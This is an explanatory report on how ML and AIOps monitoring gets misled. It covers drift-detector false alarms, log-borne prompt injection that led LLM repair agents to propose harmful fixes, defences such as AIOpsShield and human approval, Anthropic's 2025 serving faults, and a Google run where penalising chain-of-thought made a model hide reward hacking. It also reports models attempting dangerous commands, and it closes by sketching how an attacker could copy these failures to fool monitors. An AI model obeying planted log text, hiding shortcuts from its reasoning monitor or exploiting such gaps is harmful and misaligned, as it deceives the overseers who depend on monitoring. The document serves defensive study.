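In *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study of engineers who run machine-learning models, false alerts were the most common complaint about handling data errors. One engineer said that colleagues dreaded being on call because of them. That engineer's company was building a model to advise whoever was on call, for instance by showing that an alert had appeared about 1,000 times and staff had ignored it 45% of the time. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) reports that engineers silence alerts when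 there are too many, which could hide real drops in performance. According to *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), some teams ignore or disable monitoring altogether. These findings come from engineers' accounts and don't measure how many failures they missed.

Drift detectors can raise many false alarms without an attacker. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring in which the data never drifted. With the usual threshold of 0.2, a detector based on the population stability index (PSI) raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day had 50 records, on about 12 days with 150 records, and on fewer than 2 with 200. These alarms are expected, because chance alone gives a feature with ten bins an average PSI of about 9/50, or 0.18, in a sample of 50. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days at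 every sample size. Singh also writes that a stricter threshold substantially reduced false alarms for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and two others, but the counts in the detailed results are the same with and without it.

An outsider usually finds it harder to flood a model monitor than a security centre, because a drift detector reacts to totals rather than single events. In the previous section's example, the PSI passed 0.2 once the share of payments below €50 had risen from 50% to 72%. If the bank handles a million payments a day, an attacker would need about 790,000 extra small payments to cause that shift. If the bank monitors each type of shop separately and one type has 200 payments a day, about 160 extra are enough. False alarms are therefore easiest to cause in small groups, where they are also most likely to occur by chance.

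### Planted text that misled repair agents

Some companies use agents built on language models to respond to alerts, as part of AIOps ("AI for IT operations"). The agent reads the telemetry, diagnoses the fault, and proposes or carries out a repair. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) showed in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* that an outsider with no login can mislead such agents.

The attack works because servers often copy part of a failed request into their logs, so whoever sends the request writes part of the log. The attacker sends requests that cause errors and contain a plausible but false explanation of the fault and a harmful repair. The errors can also set off the alert that starts the agent, which took just over 100 failed requests within a minute in the main tests.

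The researchers tested three applications from a public benchmark: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking site. They combined these with two types of agent, two OpenAI models and three harmful repairs, and ran each of the 36 combinations five times. The agents chose the attacker's repair in about 90% of the 180 trials.

| Harmful repair | What the attacker gains | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
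| Adding a software source that the attacker controls | Can install any program | 88% |
| Downgrading a service to an older version | Can exploit its known flaws | 93% |
| Weakening a security setting, for example by turning off encryption for health checks | Can intercept or exploit what the setting protected | 88% |

The success rate was 97% for the social network, 92% for the shop and 82% for the hotel site. (A separate breakdown lists 13 failures in the hotel site's 60 trials, which would make its rate 78%.) The hotel site was harder to attack because outsiders could insert text into its telemetry only through web addresses, and the encoding of those addresses garbled the text.

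The attack's success depended heavily on the wording of the planted text. When Pasquini and colleagues instead used ten standard prompt injections, which mostly tell a model to ignore its instructions or invent a pretext for doing so, every attempt failed. The agent recognised more than half of them as malicious. The successful texts looked like the diagnosis the agent was searching for. Detectors from Microsoft and Meta missed all of these texts, and a third caught only 15%.

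The trials recorded which repair the agents proposed, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how often a human engineer would have approved it. The two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are also old by now. The attack succeeded in 96% of trials with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1.

Results for newer models vary widely. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) planted commands in cloud logs and gave eight models permission to make repairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never tried to run the planted command, while Llama 3.3 70B tried in 86.2% of trials, the highest rate of the eight. The test system intercepted the commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still attempted other dangerous commands in 19.4% of trials. Llama attempted dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless logs, so an agent with too much freedom can do damage even without an attack.

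### False alarms that trigger rollback or retraining

In an MLOps pipeline, a false alarm can trigger a rollback to an older model, and an attacker might cause a false alarm by faking a drop in performance. In the first section's example, after a week the bank knows of 800 frauds that its model caught and 50 that it missed, so apparent recall is 94%. Suppose the attacker now disputes 100 legitimate payments from accounts they control, and the bank accepts the claims and labels the payments as fraud. Apparent recall falls to 800/950, or 84%, slightly worse than the 86% that followed real tampering. A rule that triggers a rollback below 90% would replace a healthy model. If the older model catches only 700 of the 1,000 weekly frauds, another 100 get through each week until somebody reverses the rollback.

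This attack would require many accounts, and the bank might investigate the disputes before accepting them. Nobody seems to have reported it in practice. The closest experimental evidence is the 93% success rate for downgrades in the AIOps study, but those downgrades affected ordinary software, not models.

A false alarm can also trigger retraining if, as OpenSSF describes, feedback from monitoring restarts the pipeline automatically. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes how attackers can inject artificial drift while the real data are stable, raising a false alarm that forces the model to adapt unnecessarily and can use up scarce labels.

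The retraining does more harm if the attacker has prepared some of the new data. Yang and colleagues tested this kind of attack in the study of malware detectors discussed in the previous section. In their experiment, the company adds to its training set the programs that its drift detector ranks as most unusual. The attacker uploads harmless programs that contain a backdoor trigger, and the detector selects the most unusual of them. All the labels are correct, so checking them doesn't reveal the attack. But every added program in the experiment came from the attacker, which makes the attack easier than it would normally be.

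No public report seems to describe an attacker forcing a company to retrain in this way. The bank retrains every Monday anyway, so a false alarm would let the attacker choose when it retrains but little else. A false alarm would matter more to a company that retrains only after a drift alarm.

### Signing telemetry and removing untrusted text

A company can authenticate its telemetry by having each program sign the records it writes. This helps against an intruder who inserts or edits records in the log store, as long as the intruder can't use the signing key. It doesn't help against text that an attacker plants by sending it to a server, because the genuine server accurately records and signs what it received.

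The company therefore also has to treat the contents of its logs as untrusted input. Pasquini and colleagues built a defence, AIOpsShield, that does this. Before deploying the agent, the defender sends a harmless marker through every entry point and looks for it in the telemetry to find which fields outsiders can write to. AIOpsShield then replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels, such as "User#12", before the agent reads them. When the researchers repeated their attacks, none succeeded.

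AIOpsShield hardly affected the agent's ordinary work. On 12 repair and diagnosis tasks, each run three times, the agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 with it, though a test this small could miss a moderate loss. AIOpsShield can fail if the defender overlooks an entry point or if a log has no regular structure. It also removes only the text, so the failed requests still happen and can still set off an alert and start the agent.

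Simpler defences are less reliable. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small model, as a security analyst and planted text in logs to make real attacks look harmless. Without a defence, the text succeeded in 26.6% of cases on average. Telling the model that log fields were untrusted data and restricting its answers to fixed forms lowered this to 11.8%. But when the model had to summarise an incident, the most effective type of text still worked 38% of the time.

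### Approval for costly actions

Shah recommends having a person confirm every command that changes infrastructure and giving agents only the tools they need. An agent that can only read logs can't carry out a planted repair. Telling the agent not to make repairs is a weaker safeguard. With that instruction, most models almost never followed the planted commands, but Llama 3.3 70B still tried to run them in 30% of trials.

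Human approval is also less useful if the approver sees only the agent's explanation. In the AIOps study, agents sometimes made the attacker's false diagnosis more convincing by adding true details, such as the exact version of the server software. The approver needs evidence from another source. Before a rollback, the bank could run both versions of its fraud model on a trusted test set and on the disputed payments. If the disputes are false, the older model would probably have let most of those payments through too, so a rollback would not help.

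Waiting for approval delays the fix when the fault is real. In the meantime, the bank could let the system take a step that is easy to reverse, such as sending more payments to analysts. It should require approval only for disruptive actions, because people who must confirm dozens of routine requests a day may stop reading them.

### Grouping and ranking alerts

Grouping related alerts works well against a flood of repetitive ones. If the 45 extra alerts in the earlier example all come from the same rule and concern the same machine, software can combine them into one item. The team then has 7 items instead of 51, and if it checks five at random, it finds the real alert 71% of the time. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) reports that detection rules with no limit on repeated alerts cause significantly more work for analysts. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) still lists merging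 alerts from a single failure as an open problem for model monitoring.

Ranking alerts can help when the false ones are more varied. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, scored security alerts by severity, rarity, irregular timing, and the number and variety of other alerts nearby. The average AUC across eight datasets was 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone. With 50 false alerts and one real one, about 4 false alerts would rank above the real one on average at an AUC of 0.92, and about 14 at 0.72. A team that reads only the top five alerts would often reach the real one with the better ranking.

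An attacker who knows the scoring rules can exploit them. One rule treats many alerts on the same machine as a sign of danger, so an attacker could push an unimportant machine to the top of the list by triggering a flood of alerts on it. Counting different types of alert makes this harder, but an attacker may be able to trigger several types. Evidence from working security centres is also limited. Ndichu and colleagues found that only a small subset of 87 core studies of AI for alert screening had been validated in the field.

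Grouping also creates a risk that an analyst who dismisses a group of alerts as noise will dismiss a real alert along with the flood. For model monitoring, the bank could group alerts by model, feature and type of fault rather than by time alone, so that a warning about one type of shop stays separate from a flood of alerts about another.

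## Two accidents that misled monitoring: Anthropic in 2025 and Google in 2026

Confirmed cases of attackers manipulating the monitoring of a deployed model are rare, so most evidence on slow drift and false alarms comes from experiments. Accidents are better documented, because companies sometimes publish the causes and dates of their faults. Those accounts show how long a misleading reading can last and what its consequences are.

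In August 2025, three faults made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers, and the company's evaluations did not reveal the problem. In a Google training run made public in October 2026, a misapplied penalty changed what a model wrote in its reasoning. Anyone monitoring the model by reading that text would have seen an improvement while its behaviour got worse.

### Three faults in the software that runs Claude

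Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. It sells access directly and through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, all three faults were in the software that serves Claude, not in the models' weights.

| Fault | Models | Share of requests | Began | Fixed or rolled back |
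|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | 5 August | 4 September |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Not published | 25 August | 2 September |
| Probable words dropped | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Not published | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing error sent some ordinary, shorter requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens, and these requests got worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to the load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, unintentionally sent many more there. The worst hour came two days later. The share of requests misrouted never rose above 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

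The corrupted output came from a wrong setting on the TPU servers. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context, so an answer to an English question might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 had the problem only until 28 August.

The third fault had a longer history. Claude writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token and picking one at random from the most probable. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the version of Claude running on TPUs sometimes left out the most probable token. Part of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and part used more precise 32-bit numbers. Probabilities of 0.3010 and 0.3015, for example, round to the same value in 16 bits but remain different in 32, so the two parts could rank different tokens first.

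Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in late August 2025 when they rewrote the code to fix the cause. The workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in "approximate top-k", a fast method of finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The bug appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). It also depended on what ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

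Accounts of this bug differ slightly. Willison (2025), in *9th September 2025*, quotes a status notice that dates the bug from 26 August to 5 September and lists Sonnet 4 among the affected models. In its later account, Anthropic dates the Haiku 3.5 rollback to 4 September and says that engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, though they rolled the change back there too.

### Why the evaluations missed the faults

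Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks before a release. Engineers also try the new version and deploy it to a small group first. Anthropic says that its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A benchmark that scores only the final result will not detect a wrong word halfway through an answer if the result is still right.

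The company also says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. A rough calculation shows how easily noise hides a fault in 0.8% of requests. Suppose that a model normally answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly, but only 40% of those that go to the wrong servers. (The scores are invented.) The average falls by

0.008 × (80 − 40) = 0.32 percentage points

Chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. The company would need more than 60,000 questions to reduce this variation to half the size of the drop. At the peak of 16%, the average would fall by 6.4 points, which would be obvious even with 1,000 questions.

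A test can detect a routing error only if the test questions go through the same load balancer as users' requests. Anthropic's regular evaluations presumably did not cover the faulty route well enough. The company has since decided to run evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch such errors.

### What the complaints contributed

Users noticed the faults before Anthropic's evaluations detected them. Some complained in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. The complaints became more frequent and persistent, and by late August they had prompted the investigation that uncovered the faults. After the bug had gone from Haiku 3.5, user reports of matching symptoms also led engineers to the problem in Opus 3.

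The complaints were much less useful for finding the causes. Three faults with different symptoms overlapped on different platforms, while many users had no trouble. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests probably went there too, so one customer could have repeated problems while a colleague had none.

Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's change to the load balancer, which looked routine. Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so they often could not examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs.

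### Time to detection as a measure of harm

If traffic is steady, the number of bad requests a fault causes is the daily traffic multiplied by the sum of the daily affected shares. For the routing error, the 24 days from 5 to 28 August, at 0.8% a day, add up to about 19% of one day's requests. The six days from 29 August to 3 September probably exceeded that total, because they only needed an average share above 3.2% and the peak was 16%, though Anthropic has not published the average. Finding the error within three weeks would have avoided the days with the highest affected share.

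The first fix came 30 days after the routing error began. Detection took somewhat less time, since the investigation began in late August. Anthropic declared the incident resolved on 17 September in its public log, *Model output quality* (2025), but according to its post-mortem, linked from the log, the routing fix was still being installed on Bedrock.

The share of requests affected also understates how many people a fault reaches. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. If each request independently has a 0.8% chance of going wrong, a user who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance of encountering the fault. Sticky routing would have concentrated the errors on fewer people, each of whom would have had more errors than the average suggests.

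Neither figure measures how serious the bad answers were. A Thai word in an English answer is easy to notice and delete, while a subtle error in a program may go unnoticed until the program runs. In its account, Anthropic does not estimate how much the bad answers harmed its customers.

### A penalty that changed what a model wrote

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read it, or have another model read it, to look for misbehaviour such as reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. For example, a model asked to fix a program might write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers.

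Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's reasoning. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. It was a small run and not part of any production model. Over the course of training:

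- words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent
- signs of hacking in the solutions themselves became 26% more frequent
- the share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%

A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them, and the second may pay better. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an honest attempt earns one point and succeeds 60% of the time, while a shortcut always earns the point. The grader takes off half a point when it detects a shortcut, and it detects 90% of those the reasoning mentions but only 20% of the others. The average rewards are

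- honest attempt: 0.60
- shortcut mentioned in the reasoning: 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55
- shortcut not mentioned: 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90

With these rewards, training favours silent shortcuts. If the grader can't see the reasoning, it detects 20% of shortcuts whether or not the reasoning mentions them, and both kinds earn 0.90. Training then still rewards taking shortcuts, but it doesn't reward hiding them.

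Google's comparison fits this explanation. In a similar run after Google stopped the grader from seeing the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise in hacking, because a model may learn more shortcuts during training anyway.

The three results also show that a monitor's reading depends heavily on what it counts. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, it took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start.

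| What a monitor counts | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words about hacking (start = 100) | 100 | 39 | down 61% |
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 | down 10% |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 | about four times as many |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 | up 26% |

A program that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a large improvement, and even one that correctly recognised every admission would have reported a small one. But the rise is relative, so it could be from 1% of solutions to 1.26%, or from 40% to about 50%.

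### The same error at other companies

OpenAI had already warned in 2025 that strong supervision of a model's reasoning can teach the model to hide its intentions while it continues to misbehave. Developers have nevertheless made this mistake several times by accident. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Anthropic for it in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" means chain of thought). Redwood added that the errors undermined the claims in Anthropic's risk report less than they might have, because Anthropic did not rely much on reading the models' reasoning to support them.

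OpenAI found through an automated search that it, too, had accidentally graded the reasoning in training runs for several released models, although Redwood Research said the company seemed to have avoided the problem. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI reports no clear loss in its ability to monitor the models, though it can't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough training pressure of this kind would make the reasoning less informative.

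Google's figures therefore may not hold for every run with the same mistake. The strength of the penalty and the number of training steps may both matter, but nobody has yet published a comparison that varies them. OpenAI's result does show that a company can make this mistake in models it releases and find out only afterwards.

### What an attacker could copy

Anthropic's measurements were too coarse to show why its service had gotten worse. In Google's run, training changed the measurement itself. The two weaknesses would help different attackers.

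Someone who can edit a serving system's settings could imitate the routing error by sending a small share of requests to a badly configured server. They could make the change on the day of a routine update, so that staff blame the update, and keep the share too small to stand out from normal variation. With sticky routing, they could direct the harm at particular customers. They might choose customers that use the model through automated programs, because such programs rarely report problems and privacy rules would make it harder for staff to inspect unreported requests.

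An attacker who wanted to copy Google's error would need access to the training code, but perhaps only to the line that decides which text the grader receives. The change looks like an effort to discourage cheating, and the model would reach the approval gate with cleaner reasoning. The effect is also harder to undo than the falsified gradient readings that engineers at ByteDance described. A clean copy of the software corrects a false reading at once, but a model that has learned to leave something out will keep doing so whichever program monitors it. The company has to retrain the model or go back to a version saved before the penalty took effect.

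The accidents are a poor guide to how often such an attack would succeed. An attacker could react when engineers started looking, and would avoid conspicuous errors such as the Thai words that appeared in English text. But an attacker would also have to create the confusion that arose by chance at Anthropic when three faults overlapped. Both companies were free to examine their own systems and knew that their staff had meant no harm, so neither account shows whether a review would have identified a deliberate change.

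### Finding small faults and keeping a signal honest

After the incident, Anthropic developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones, and added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It replaced approximate top-k with an exact method, accepting a small loss in efficiency. It also planned tools for investigating complaints without giving up users' privacy.

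A fault like the routing error is far easier to find if the company records which group of servers handled each test question and compares the groups' scores. In the example above, the overall average fell by only 0.32 points, but the wrong servers scored 40% and the others 80%. With 100 questions in each group, chance typically moves the difference by about 6 points, so a gap of 40 points is clearly not due to chance. Measuring each platform and model version separately would also have helped to tell the three faults apart.

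The main precaution for written reasoning is not to reward or penalise it. Dragan and Popa give the accidental run as an example of why Google follows this rule. OpenAI's GPT-4o update had a related weakness, because users' votes served both as a reward and as evidence that the new version was good.

A rule of this kind needs an automatic check, since all three companies broke it by mistake. Before a run, engineers could put a harmless marker word in some sample reasoning and search for it in everything the grader receives. During the run, they could compare the reasoning with the finished solutions. In Google's case, hacking words in the reasoning fell by 61% while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, so the number of hacking words per suspicious solution dropped to 0.39 / 1.26, or about 31% of its starting value. An alarm on that ratio would have gone off, even though the word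 count alone suggested that hacking had declined.
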